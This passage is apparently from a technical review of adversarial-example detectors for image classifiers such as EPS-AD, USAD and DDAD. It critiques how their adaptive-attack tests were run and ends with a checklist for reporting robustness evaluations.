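The results are compatible with that explanation but don't establish it. At α = 1, 96% of the attacked images used to compute the AUROC of 0.9154 didn't fool the classifier. If the test used the usual 500 attacked images, only 20 fooled it. The detector could have ranked all 20 as less suspicious than every natural image and still reached the reported figure with an AUROC of 0.954 on the other 480. The attack may not have caused all 20 errors, because standard classifiers mislabel about 4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Computing the AUROC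 only on successful attacks would settle this.

The success rates at the intermediate weights matter more, because about three quarters of the fall in AUROC happens by α = 10⁻⁵. The AUROC at that weight is 0.935, which corresponds to catching roughly 43% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, assuming Gaussian values with equal spread. If most attacks still succeeded at that weight, EPS-AD would have a serious weakness, but the case for it would be much stronger if few did.

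The attack also appears to have been badly optimised. Leaving every image unaltered would give an AUROC of about 0.5 and about as many wrong labels as the attack achieved at α = 1, so the attack did much worse than no attack. A competent optimiser weighted mainly towards evasion should at least have returned to something close to the original image. One possible cause is PGD's random start, which leaves noise in the image that a few steps of fixed size may not remove.

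Zhang and colleagues describe five attack steps as their default and mention no other number for this test. They also don't say whether the attack averaged its gradient over the random noise that EPS-AD adds. Without averaging, each step partly follows noise that will differ when the detector examines the finished image. The test also covers only CIFAR-10, although EPS-AD's advantage over simpler detectors is largest on ImageNet.

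### Why one adaptive test is weak evidence

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but their tests had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Using existing techniques, Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences. No single strategy worked against every defence, and they concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

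One fault they describe is an attack objective whose maximum need not be a successful attack, so even a perfect optimiser can fail. The weighted sum in the EPS-AD test has this problem when α is large, because an unaltered image scores well on it without fooling the classifier.

The purification defence of Yoon and colleagues proved much less accurate under a better attack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-evaluated it in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, along with eight other defences that do extra computation on each test image. They calculated the attack's gradient through the whole defence, including the cleaning that the original attack had ignored, and averaged it over many draws of the noise. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from the reported 69.71% to 33.7%. The undefended classifier scored 0%, so cleaning does help, but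 it made classification take 176 times as long.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured 33.48% for the same defence. Because they used different attack settings, the close agreement makes it unlikely that the lower figure is specific to one attack. They also tested DiffPure and GDMP, two defences that clean images with diffusion models. The table gives the remaining accuracy under three kinds of attack. For the last column, they sometimes had to use a shorter version of the cleaning process to fit the calculation into memory.

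| Defence | Gradient ignores the cleaning | AutoAttack | PGD with gradient through the cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 66.91% | 59.53% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | – | 24.06% |

AutoAttack is a standard benchmark, but against these defences it was much weaker than PGD with the better gradient. Its many steps and restarts don't compensate for the randomness of the defences. EPS-AD also uses random noise and repeated passes through a score network, the two features that made these defences hard to test, so good results against AutoAttack, or against five steps of PGD, are weak evidence of robustness. Its detection rate wouldn't necessarily fall by half too, since a detector has a different task.

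Croce and colleagues tested the version of Yoon and colleagues' defence that adds heavy noise to every image, so their figure doesn't include the further risk from attacks that get past the score-norm threshold.

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues described a detector based on diffusion models, which their reference identifies as EPS-AD, as "vulnerable to diffusion-based adaptive attacks". They did not test it themselves but cited two papers on attacks. One concerns attacks on purification. The other introduced Diff-PGD, and EPS-AD did much worse than guessing on Diff-PGD when Wang and colleagues tested it. The weakness is therefore real, but "adaptive" is misleading for Diff-PGD, which wasn't designed to evade EPS-AD. This is worse for a defender, because an attacker could get past the detector without knowing it exists.

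### False alarms on harmless changes

A detector in use will also receive natural images that differ from the ones used to set its threshold, such as photographs that are compressed, blurred, or taken with a new camera. Zhang and colleagues did not test EPS-AD on such changes. A threshold on the score norm would probably flag grainy images and pass blurred ones, as it did in the tests of Yoon and colleagues. Strong compression removes fine texture but adds visible block edges, so its net effect on the score norm is hard to predict.

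EPS-AD compares whole vectors with a reference set, so it could flag an image for being unusually smooth as well as unusually noisy. But the Diff-PGD result suggests that EPS-AD's trained kernel may treat very smooth images as especially natural, and only measurement can show which effect is stronger.

Zhou and colleagues made such a measurement for their own group test. They set the false-alarm rate to 5% on CIFAR-10, then tested groups of 50 unaltered images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs. The false-alarm rate rose to 7.8% for one of the detector's two statistics and 9.8% for the other. CIFAR-10.1 differs only mildly from CIFAR-10, so heavy compression or a very different camera could have a larger effect.

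The problem did not show up in the AUROC, which was 0.9996 for one statistic and 1.0000 for the other when separating unaltered CIFAR-10.1 groups from groups of attacked images. The AUROC can stay high because it is calculated over all possible thresholds, while a detector in use has only one. Suppose a detector's values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for natural images and 6 for attacked images, and the threshold gives 1% false alarms. If a new camera raises the natural values by 1, the false-alarm rate rises to about 9%, but the AUROC falls only from 0.99999 to 0.9998.

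Resetting the threshold can fix this if the designer has examples of the shift. When Zhou and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms on CIFAR-10.1, both statistics still detected more than 99.5% of the attacked groups. They suggest testing whether two sets of images differ by more than an acceptable amount, instead of whether they come from the same distribution. Similarly, the designer of a score-based detector could include compressed, blurred and differently photographed images when setting the threshold, but this would lower the detection rate for attacks that resemble those changes.

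### Testing images in batches

Unlike noised copies of one image, a batch of different images can contain more information than a single image if several of them are attacked. The detector then decides whether the batch as a whole looks natural.

Older batch tests use the MMD and need large batches. Zhou and colleagues evaluated one that compares the classifier's features for attacked and natural images. It detected 91% of batches of 100 attacked images, 78% of batches of 50, and 59% of batches of 20.

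Their own method, USAD (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection), looks for two other differences. One is how widely the features spread across the batch. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread is

V = 1 − (average similarity between different images in the batch),

and the test statistic is the squared difference between the V of the batch and the V of a natural reference set. If the average similarity is 0.6 in the reference set and 0.4 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.6 and the statistic is 0.04. The other part adds random noise to each image 200 times and compares how the features respond. USAD combines the two parts, taking into account how strongly they are correlated on natural images.

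On CIFAR-10, USAD detected nearly all ten-image batches with PGD at 4/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate, but this result depends on the classifier, which was a fairly small network. For a larger network of the kind Zhang and colleagues used, USAD detected 96% of batches of 50 PGD images and 86% of batches of 50 BIM images.

USAD is also fast, taking 0.13 seconds for a batch of 50 CIFAR-10 images and 0.77 seconds for 50 ImageNet images. Per image, it takes about a sixteenth as long as EPS-AD on CIFAR-10 and less than a hundredth as long on ImageNet, although the two methods were timed on different graphics cards.

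Zhou and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks designed to fool the classifier while lowering the detection statistic. The table shows the share of batches detected.

| Statistic | 10 images, PGD | 10 images, adaptive | 50 images, PGD | 50 images, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 19% | 100% | 61% |
| Response to noise | 49% | 39% | 100% | 91% |
| USAD (both) | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

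The spread is the best single statistic against ordinary attacks but the worst against adaptive ones. A designer who tested only on ordinary attacks would therefore have chosen the wrong statistic.

A second adaptive attack, based on CW, was far more effective against USAD, which detected only 44.8% of batches of 50, compared with 100% under adaptive PGD. Perturbation Forgery, the detector that Wang and colleagues trained on imitation attacks, detected none of the individual images when the attack targeted it. Neither set of results includes the number of images that still fooled the classifier, and the EPS-AD test has the same gap. But the difference between 100% and 44.8% illustrates why testing against a single adaptive attack is not enough.

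Natural images in the batch also make adversarial ones harder to detect. The next table gives USAD's detection rate for batches of mostly natural images, with a budget of 8/255, a reference set of 100 images and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Share of attacked images | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

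When 2% of the images are attacked, USAD's detection rate is barely above its false-alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues calculate that halving the share of attacked images requires about four times as many effective samples. For n reference images and m images in the batch, the effective number is nm/(n + m). With 100 reference images, this is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, so a batch 20 times larger provides less than three times as many effective samples. Enlarging the reference set as well would help more.

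A batch test that raises an alarm doesn't identify the attacked images. Zhou and colleagues propose ranking the images by how much each contributes to the statistic, but their false-alarm guarantee applies to the batch as a whole, not to individual images. They also suggest running a single-image detector on flagged batches. If that detector were EPS-AD, its slow score computation would run on only a small part of the traffic.

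### Cleaning a suspicious batch

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, use the MMD both to detect attacks and to train a network that cleans them. It works as follows:

1. Train a kernel on the classifier's features so that the MMD separates natural from attacked images as reliably as possible.
2. Add Gaussian noise to attacked images and train a denoiser on them. Its training loss combines the MMD between cleaned and natural images with the classifier's loss on the cleaned images.
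3. In use, compare each batch of 100 images with a natural reference set. If the MMD is below a threshold, classify the images as they are. Otherwise, clean the whole batch first.

A false alarm does little harm in DDAD, as in the defence of Yoon and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, DDAD correctly classified 94.2% of natural images and 67.5% of images attacked at 8/255. The attack had access to the whole defence, used 200 steps, and averaged over the random noise. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same size in the comparison reached 87.5% on natural images and 63.4% on attacked ones. On ImageNet at 4/255, DDAD correctly classified 53.9% of attacked images, compared with 42.2% for the best purification method.

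These figures apply only when natural and attacked images arrive in separate batches. In mixed batches, accuracy fell from over 90% to about 80% as the share of attacked images rose to around 30%, because the detector often let the whole batch through without cleaning. Overall accuracy also understates the damage. If a batch with ten attacked images passes as natural, the classifier can get all ten wrong and still be about 85% accurate on the batch.

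DDAD comes with a theorem that supports the explanation Zhang and colleagues gave for the adaptive test of EPS-AD. Assuming that attacks never change the true label,

error on attacked images ≤ error on natural images + d,

where d is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. The misclassified images are one such set, so the two error rates cannot differ by more than that. An attacker who made attacked images follow exactly the natural distribution would gain nothing.

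But to evade a real detector, the attacker only has to reduce the distance that the detector measures, with one kernel and one set of features. That distance can be small while d is large. The theorem explains why perfect evasion would defeat the attack's purpose, but it doesn't guarantee that any given detector is hard to evade.

### A reporting checklist

Croce and colleagues recommend testing a defence with attacks transferred from the undefended classifier, attacks that see only its outputs, and attacks with full access. For a score-based detector, a useful report would also include:

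- **Joint success.** At a stated false-alarm rate, the share of attacked images that both fool the classifier and pass the detector, for every weight on evasion.
- **AUROC on successful attacks only**, with the number of images it is based on.
- **Attack effort.** The number of steps, restarts and noise draws, and evidence that increasing them no longer helps the attacker.
- **Sanity checks.** An adaptive attack should achieve at least as much joint success as an ordinary one, and a heavy weight on evasion should bring the AUROC down to about 0.5 or lower.
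- **Generative attacks**, both standard ones and versions that target the detector.
- **Harmless changes.** The false-alarm rate on compressed, blurred and noisy images and on photographs from a new camera, without resetting the threshold.
- **Choice of settings.** The images and attacks used to choose the noise levels, kernel and threshold, kept separate from those in the final test.
- **Batch details**, where they apply: the size of the batch and of the reference set, and detection rates for batches in which only a few images are attacked.
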